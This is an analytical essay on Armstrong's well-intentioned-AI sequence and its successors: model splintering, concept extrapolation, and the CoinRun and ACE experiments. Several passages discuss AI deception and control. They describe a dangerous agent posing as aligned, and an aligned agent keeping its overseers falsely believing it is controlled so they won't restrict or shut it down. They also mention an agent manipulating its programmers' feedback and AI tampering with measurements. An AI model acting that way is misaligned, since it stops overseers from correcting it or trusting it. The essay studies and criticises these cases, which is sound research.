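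The controlled agent is not necessarily honest, either. If management expects every director to pad budget requests by 10%, a controlled director who needs 100 will ask for 110, because management would assume that a director asking for 100 needed only about 91. The agent aims to give management accurate beliefs, and here a false statement does that better than a true one. Armstrong adds that it isn't easy to define when a person understands what an agent is doing. A well-intentioned controlled agent would therefore have to work out what control means without exploiting flaws in the definition, much as the earlier AIs do with "dumbbell" and "cured".

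### Why good intentions are hard to recognise

When the aligned director overspends, management sees an agent exceed its instructions for reasons management cannot immediately check. A dangerous agent with its own goals would look the same, and both would give similar explanations of why overspending helped the company. Armstrong compares this to the classical principal–agent problem, in which somebody has to rely on an agent who knows more than they do.

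He also argues that the mere possibility of aligned but uncontrolled agents makes dangerous ones harder to detect. Suppose a company has 100 directors, five of them dangerous, and all five overspend. If the other 95 are controlled, they stay within budget, so every overspender is dangerous. If the other 95 are aligned and capable, all 100 overspend, and management can't tell from the overspending which five are dangerous. Armstrong therefore expects a dangerous agent to do best by pretending to be aligned.

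Closer monitoring of each director's actions and plans could give management more information. The monitoring of AI systems is a present-day parallel, though not one Armstrong draws. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (AI Security Institute, 2026) describes pre-deployment tests which indicate that AI systems are losing several of the properties that let monitors catch them.

Armstrong thinks the combined design is generally best if management is unsure of the agent. It serves the company less well than a purely aligned agent would, but makes dramatic failure less likely and lets management keep some control. This is a reasonable trade, because an agent that wants management to have control will do less damage if it has misunderstood the company's goal. But the design doesn't solve the problem of recognizing a dangerous agent. The combined agent also overspends, so management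 can't tell the two apart by their spending, and a dangerous agent can also claim to value management's control.

The design also leaves open how much control should count. Armstrong writes only that the agent's goal increases when either part does, and suggests that the company's goal might come first. By contrast, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (Revell, 2026) describes Microsoft's draft code for its own models as focused on human control.

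Management may mistake a controlled agent for an aligned one and approve its strange decisions, assuming that the agent has good reasons it cannot explain. The agent may then sacrifice the company's goal without anyone objecting. Its desire to keep management informed may lead it to point out the mistake, which would solve the problem, but Armstrong does not assume that this will happen.

Armstrong is less worried about an aligned agent that management believes is controlled. While it is weak or ignorant, it should act like a controlled agent anyway. He admits that once it is powerful, it would probably still want management to believe it was controlled, because management might otherwise restrict it or turn it off. It would generally behave as expected, but would use the "grey zones" of management's misunderstanding to push outcomes towards the company's real goal.

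This admission is more troubling than Armstrong suggests. The agent has good intentions and still lets the people it serves keep a false belief about it, so that they won't interfere. The company may benefit if the agent understands its goal perfectly, but if the agent is slightly wrong, it has made it harder for management to find and correct the error. The earlier posts show how easily a well-intentioned AI can be wrong about what people want. The classifier and the maze agent in those posts were safer when they asked, but a capable aligned agent has a reason to stop asking, at least about itself, once it is confident of its answers. A strong enough desire to remain under control would counteract this.

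### Readers in 2020

The sequence attracted little public discussion. Armstrong's page collecting the posts shows four comments on the first, none on the second or third, and two on the fourth. Those two were a draft of Rohin Shah's review and a brief reply approving it. The page also shows the posts' scores from readers' votes, which were 35, 20, 22 and 26, in order.

Shah (2020) reviewed the sequence in *The Precipice we're standing at*, the 1 April 2020 issue of his Alignment Newsletter, and wrote that he liked it. When he meets a potential problem in AI safety, he often asks why it doesn't also affect humans and how they have managed to solve it. He saw the sequence as primarily this kind of reasoning. He thought it made a good case that, "with sufficient conservatism", good intentions would plausibly make many problems fairly mild, even for an AI that knows very little, struggles to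 communicate with people or thinks in the wrong concepts.

In the same issue, commenting on another researcher's work, Shah gives an analogy that helps explain his optimism. He and his friends are all confused about human values, but he still considers them more or less aligned with him, and he thinks superintelligent AI systems that resembled them would be broadly fine. The comparison supports Armstrong's hope that an AI can be helpful without a complete theory of what people want. But friends already share most of the web of connotations that Armstrong's surgeon has to reconstruct from patient records, so they wouldn't need follow-up data to rule out the acid.

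Shah does not say how much conservatism is sufficient. With the numbers in the surgery example, any a above about 0.003 rules out the acid. If the records barely register death, the AI needs an a above about 0.03 to rule it out, and it cannot tell from those records that something important is missing.

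## From the sequence to value extrapolation, 2020 to 2026

Later in 2020, Armstrong wrote a long post on model splintering, which formalizes the problems his well-intentioned AIs faced. He had become convinced that nearly all of AI safety shares one difficulty. Somebody states a goal or a safety measure in terms of an imperfect model of the world, and when the model changes, the statement no longer has a clear meaning. He wrote that this idea was already implicit in the sequence's example of the AI that treats cancer patients. A splintered goal also looks a lot like the dumbbell classifier's split category, but that is only a resemblance.

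### Red cubes and blue eggs

In Armstrong's formalism, a model has three parts, M = {F, E, Q}. F is the set of features it uses, E is the set of environments in which it is valid, and Q is a probability distribution that predicts some features from others. In a model of ideal gases, F contains pressure, volume, temperature and amount of gas, E covers ordinary conditions, and Q is the ideal gas law.

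A refinement is a new model that covers at least the same environments and does better by some standard, such as accuracy. The van der Waals equations refine the ideal gas law by adding a feature that differs from gas to gas, the volume that the molecules themselves occupy. One old environment can then correspond to several new ones, and a function q maps each of these back to the old one by dropping the added feature. If R is a reward on the old model, a refactoring of R is a reward R* on the new model that agrees with it wherever the old model applies:

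R*(e*) = R(q(e*)).

Armstrong illustrates this with two imaginary kinds of object borrowed from the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. Rubes are smooth red cubes that don't glow, and bleggs are furry blue eggs that do. Suppose the reward is the number of red things, and the AI's first model includes only colour and texture. When the AI starts to notice shape and glow, "count red things" and "count cubes" are both refactorings of its reward, because every red thing in training was a cube. Any weighted sum of red, smooth, cube and dark whose weights add up to 1 is also a refactoring.

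One of Armstrong's stranger sums is cube + ½ smooth + ½ dark − red, which subtracts a point for being red even though rubes are red. It still gives every rube 1 + ½ + ½ − 1 = 1 and every blegg 0, as the designers wanted. If the AI later finds a smooth, dark, blue cube, this reward scores the cube 2, the same as two rubes, while "count red things" scores it 0.

A reward splinters when the new model allows several natural refactorings that disagree. Extra features alone don't cause this, since the refactorings all agree until something like a blue cube turns up. The definition only counts natural refactorings because rules like "Count red things, except this one" also fit the training data. If the AI had to take such rules seriously, every new object would splinter every reward, even an exact copy of an old one. Armstrong's definition therefore relies on simplicity and approximate agreement.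 He admits that these are "weaselly terms" and suggests measuring degrees of splintering instead.

The formalism gives the AI a general signal for when to be cautious, which the sequence lacked. Armstrong wants an AI to become conservative when its reward splinters, and very conservative when it splinters badly. Because human feedback is slow and expensive, those are also the best times to ask for it. The signal can cover features that nobody noticed in training. If the AI learns that all its training rubes contained palladium but many rubes elsewhere contain vanadium, it can tell that it has gone out of distribution.

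The AI has to compare each new model directly with its training model. Suppose it knows only about colour when it moves into a wider world where colour and shape vary independently. "Count red things" carries over to that world, and carries over again when the AI later learns about shape. Each step seems safe, but an AI that went straight from the training data to the final model would see that it couldn't tell whether it was meant to count red things or cubes. The same rule applies to the AI surgeon's series of small, approved changes.

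Asking people doesn't always help, because their own concepts can split too. Honour once seemed to be a single thing, but has since split into reputation, chastity, personal integrity, vengeance and more. Armstrong distinguishes preferences that people have but haven't expressed in enough detail from preferences that are undefined. More feedback helps with the first kind, but for the second the AI also needs a way to resolve the ambiguity.

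A commenter objected that an AI can go out of distribution without changing its model. A classifier trained on black cats and white dogs may sort animals by colour, and it would use the same features when shown a white cat. Armstrong replied that the remedies might be the same in both cases. That is true if the classifier also represents shape, because the white cat's colour and shape then point to different labels. If it represents only colour, its model doesn't splinter and it has no sign of a problem. The commenter also cautioned that no measure of uncertainty would catch every bad situation, and Armstrong answered that he saw detection as a matter of degree.

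### The robot that improves its own goal

Armstrong cites the sequence in *The blue-minimising robot and model splintering*, a post of 28 May 2021 that follows an AI that starts with a crude reward and becomes enormously powerful. The robot comes from *The Blue-Minimizing Robot*, an older post by the blogger Scott Alexander. The robot shoots a laser at anything that looks blue, and Alexander's point was that it only executes a program and isn't really minimising anything. Armstrong imagines that its designers trained it with rewards for destroying blue objects and designed it to improve its reward function as it learns.

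His robot notices that most of the blue things are cancer cells that somebody has dyed. The match isn't perfect, since some healthy cells are blue and some dye floats free, and the robot gets a low reward if it blasts too hard. It concludes that its reward may be a noisy approximation of "destroy cancer cells". Armstrong divides what it does into seven stages:

1. It detects that its stated goal correlates with plausible alternatives.
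2. It becomes conservative, or asks which goal its programmers want.
3. It repeats this as it learns more.
4. It detects that their feedback can be wrong, and that it can manipulate them.
5. It combines their actual feedback with what idealised, less biased versions of them would say.
6. Once it can predict their feedback completely, it becomes permanently somewhat conservative.
7. It extends its goals automatically, using what it has learned about extending them.

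The classifier and the maze agent already do much of what the first three stages require, and the AI surgeon distrusts its feedback. The last three stages go further, to a robot that could cure cancer by making a suggestion to the right scientist, or could take over the world. Armstrong stresses that none of this would happen unless somebody designed it in. He thinks it may be possible because people manage all seven stages, at least imperfectly.

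A commenter who usually thinks about AI systems that plan with a learned model of the world went through the story step by step. The commenter thought that noticing correlated features would happen to some extent by default, and that conservatism seemed feasible. Asking seemed very hard, because the robot's concepts would be patterns within patterns of sensory data, which would be hard to present to a programmer. The commenter also saw no principled rule for when to ask, and thought that asking too often would make the AI much less useful. The commenter didn't know how anyone would implement repeating the process or correcting for the programmers' biases. The obvious method was to make the AI want to extrapolate its goals well, but that would mean building an AI that wants to be helpful and hoping the rest followed.

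Another reader asked why the robot would care about the idealised goal and not just its reward signal. Armstrong replied that getting it to do so was the aim. He said it is easy to program an AI that doesn't care much about its reward signal, and the difficulty is making it not care in the specific way that aligns it with people's preferences. Both exchanges return to an assumption of the sequence, whose AIs treat their rewards as evidence because Armstrong stipulated that they were well-intentioned. The robot's designers would have to build that attitude into it.

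The sixth stage also has a problem. If the robot can predict every answer, asking tells it nothing new. But if it were wrongly certain of its predictions, it would stop learning from the answers just as readily, even though a surprising answer is how it would discover its mistake. Its permanent conservatism limits the damage but doesn't correct the mistake. Armstrong later judged the topic very important but the post "not brilliantly written". He considered it more an idea for an approach than a worked-out theory, and had not yet found time to revisit it.

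### A company and four terms

Armstrong and his collaborator Rebecca Gorman turned this work into a company, Aligned AI. According to EA Forum's *Aligned AI*, it launched in February 2022 as a benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a declared public purpose, to reduce existential risk through value extrapolation. In *We're Aligned AI, AMA*, Armstrong wrote that it would develop scalable solutions to the alignment problem and distribute them to those building powerful AI. Asked why it wasn't a charity, Gorman recalled that she would ask "But what about everybody else?" back when Armstrong expected labs such as DeepMind and OpenAI to adopt alignment research.

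The two also distinguished four terms they had been using loosely. Value splintering is model splintering that makes a reward or goal invalid. Concept extrapolation carries a concept over to the new model, and value extrapolation does this for the concepts on which a goal depends. For example, a network of detectors may reward an AI for reducing the concentration of a gas in the atmosphere. If the AI tampers with the detectors, their signal no longer reflects the actual concentration, and value extrapolation would mean still trying to reduce that concentration. Armstrong considers concept extrapolation necessary and almost sufficient for aligning AI.

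### Happy faces and a longer blockchain

He defended this view in 2022 on AXRP, a podcast about AI safety research, in the episode *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*. One of his examples was a small benchmark that his company had published. In the training images, smiling people have the word "happy" written across them and unsmiling people have the word "sad". Later images mix these pairings, so a smiling face may have the word "sad" across it. The AI has to detect that expression and text no longer match, and produce one candidate rule based on expression and another based on text.

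Armstrong used an even simpler case to discuss how the AI would know that there are only two features. Each training image shows either a zero above a zero or a one above a one. People see two features, the top digit and the bottom digit, but every curve of every digit could also be used to classify the images. The AI can narrow these down with unlabelled images. If they show a zero above a one, the useful split is between the top and bottom digits, but if they mix the left and right halves of digits, a different split is useful.

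This partly answers the commenter who had argued that Armstrong's classifier started with human-like features. The AI doesn't need to be told in advance that digits are natural units, because it can detect which parts vary together. In a benchmark, though, the designers choose unlabelled images that separate the features they care about, so some of the human knowledge is now in the data instead of the AI.

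The podcast's host, Daniel Filan, raised the more general objection that the world is always new in some respect. For example, the Bitcoin blockchain, a public record of transactions, keeps reaching new lengths. Suppose an AI has learned that Filan wants a high bank balance. All the evidence also fits the theory that he wants a high balance until the blockchain reaches a certain length, and a low one after that. Once the blockchain reaches that length, being conservative doesn't help, because no balance is good according to both theories.

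Armstrong agreed that splintering happens constantly and that the number of possible extrapolations is huge, but he didn't think the number of acceptable ones was huge. He argued that if a preference were going to reverse, the person's behaviour should show some sign of it beforehand. Without such a sign, the AI should ignore the possibility, just as scientists ignore the theory that gravity will reverse next Tuesday. He added that strange extrapolations tend to cancel out, since for every theory in which Filan's preference reverses, there is another in which it becomes twice as strong.

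Whether they cancel depends on the probabilities. If the AI is 80% sure that the preference keeps its strength of 1, and gives 10% each to reversal and doubling, the average is 0.8 − 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.9, so little changes. If it gives 50% each to no change and reversal, the average is zero and it stops caring about the balance. Filan pointed out that Armstrong needed a prior over concepts. Armstrong suggested basing it on the greater complexity of reversals compared with constancy, and on people's statements that they don't want their values to flip for no reason. He was also willing to have programmers hand-code a rule against unexplained reversals. These answers are sensible, but they put a good deal of human judgement into the AI before it starts extrapolating.

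Armstrong also used AXRP to correct two misunderstandings. People thought he was relying on human feedback to choose between extrapolations, but he called asking a human a practical stopgap for current systems that would ultimately fail. They also concentrated on how the AI should choose, while he thought it was harder to get the right extrapolation among the candidates. If an AI is hesitating between making videos of happy people and making people happy, most of the problem is already solved, because it can compromise or somebody can tell it which they meant. Armstrong's maze example skipped the step of generating candidates, since the agent had its six from the start.

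### Teaching an agent to want the coin

Aligned AI's method for producing candidates is the Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation, or ACE. *CoinRun* (Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues, 2023) tests it on a simple platform game. During training, the coin is always at the right end of the level, so "get the coin" and "go right" earn the same reward. In the test, the coin can be anywhere.

An agent with ordinary training reached the coin in 59.1% of 50,000 test levels, barely better than a crude policy of moving right and jumping, which bumped into the coin in 55.5%. In one level, the trained agent kept jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin behind it. The ACE agent explored 50 of the new levels without receiving any reward and produced two candidate rewards, one for reaching the coin and one for reaching the right-hand end. A "prudent" version maximised the average of the two and reached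 the coin in 65.4% of levels. In another version, a person looked at one picture typical of each candidate and picked the coin, and the agent then reached it in 71.7%.

The prudent agent pursues both candidates when it can't ask, as Armstrong recommended in the maze. Its improvement over the crude policy was about three-fifths as large as that of the agent given the human answer. The paper's subtitle, "Solving Goal Misgeneralisation", is too strong for one game in which the best agent missed more than a quarter of the coins. Some of the ACE agent's gain may come from practice, because it practised on the new levels using its own estimated reward and the ordinary agent did not. The paper treats ACE as proprietary and doesn't explain how it finds its candidates.

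### How ACE works

Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues (2025) supplied the explanation in *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement*. The paper, published in September, is the latest in this line of work, and no 2026 work on value extrapolation by Armstrong or Aligned AI has been found. It cites the post on model splintering, which connects it indirectly to the sequence.

ACE starts with labelled training data in which two concepts always agree, and unlabelled data in which they sometimes don't. It trains a network with two "heads", which give separate yes-or-no answers and must both fit the labels. ACE then looks for the unlabelled examples on which the heads are most likely to disagree. If one head gives a picture a 40% chance of being a dumbbell and the other gives it 70%, the chance that the first would answer no and the second yes is 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42. The chance of the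 opposite disagreement is 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12.

ACE selects the unlabelled examples on which the heads are most likely to give opposing answers, and trains the heads to give those answers more confidently. It doesn't train on the other unlabelled examples. As it repeats this, a slight difference between the heads can grow into two distinct concepts, such as the metal and the arm. Someone can then use a few labelled examples to choose between them.

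The designers have to set a minimum for the "mix rate", the proportion of unlabelled examples on which the concepts disagree. This minimum determines how many examples ACE selects. With a minimum of 0.5, it selects 32 out of 64. Two rival methods rely on stronger assumptions. DivDis trains the heads to be statistically independent, which typically suits a mix rate of about 0.5, and D-BAT trains them to disagree on every unlabelled example.

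Daniels and colleagues compared the methods on six datasets of images, text and artificial points, with mix rates from 0.1 to 1. ACE with a minimum of 0.1 did best when the true rate was 0.1, but got worse as the rate rose. With a minimum of 0.5, it did best at rates of 0.5 and above, but poorly below that. They also tested the methods on photographs of water birds and land birds, with most birds in the training data shown against matching backgrounds. The table gives percentage accuracy. The worst group is the combination of bird and background on which each method was least accurate.

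| Method | Bird | Bird, worst group | Background |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 84.7 | 51.1 | 63.1 |
| D-BAT | 60.2 | 33.1 | 68.7 |
| DivDis | 91.0 | 67.7 | 72.9 |
| ACE, minimum 0.1 | 88.9 | 53.9 | 74.0 |
| ACE, minimum 0.5 | 92.8 | 70.9 | 90.7 |

ACE's lead over DivDis on birds is within the variation between runs. Its lead on backgrounds is large, and shows that its second head learned a concept people would recognise, although nobody had labelled the backgrounds. The researchers used the true test labels to match each head to a concept, so the scores measure whether ACE produced the right candidates, which Armstrong considers the harder part, and not whether it could choose between them.

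They also applied ACE to measurement tampering, where an AI may fake the readings people use to check its work. ACE had to separate real successes from fake ones. On one dataset it came within one percentage point of the best existing method, and on another it clearly beat the simple baselines, but it wasn't the best method on either. It used none of the untrustworthy readings, which could make it useful against an AI that never leaves traces of failed tampering.

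Daniels and colleagues acknowledge two basic limits. ACE is sensitive to the minimum mix rate, and they chose the threshold used to estimate that rate with knowledge of the true rates and test results. The heads may also learn to disagree about something irrelevant while both still fit the training labels, which is a practical version of Filan's objection.

Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification*, had already found two serious weaknesses in DivDis and D-BAT. Accuracy fell by up to 30 percentage points when the unlabelled data had the wrong mix of examples, and by up to 20 points when they replaced the best choice of network design and prior training with the second best. The choice of data and the choice of network also interact. By changing the unlabelled data, they could make one type of network succeed and another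 do no better than guessing, or the reverse. They did not test ACE, which addresses the first weakness by requiring only a minimum mix rate. It is unclear whether ACE shares the second, because Daniels and colleagues did not compare different types of network on the same dataset.

Benoit and colleagues agree with Armstrong that producing candidates is the critical step, since no later choice can recover a concept the method never found. But they saw no meaningful improvement from training more than two candidates. ACE's experiments also use two heads, on datasets where researchers had arranged for two concepts to compete. By comparison, the dumbbell classifier with ten features had 1,023 candidates.
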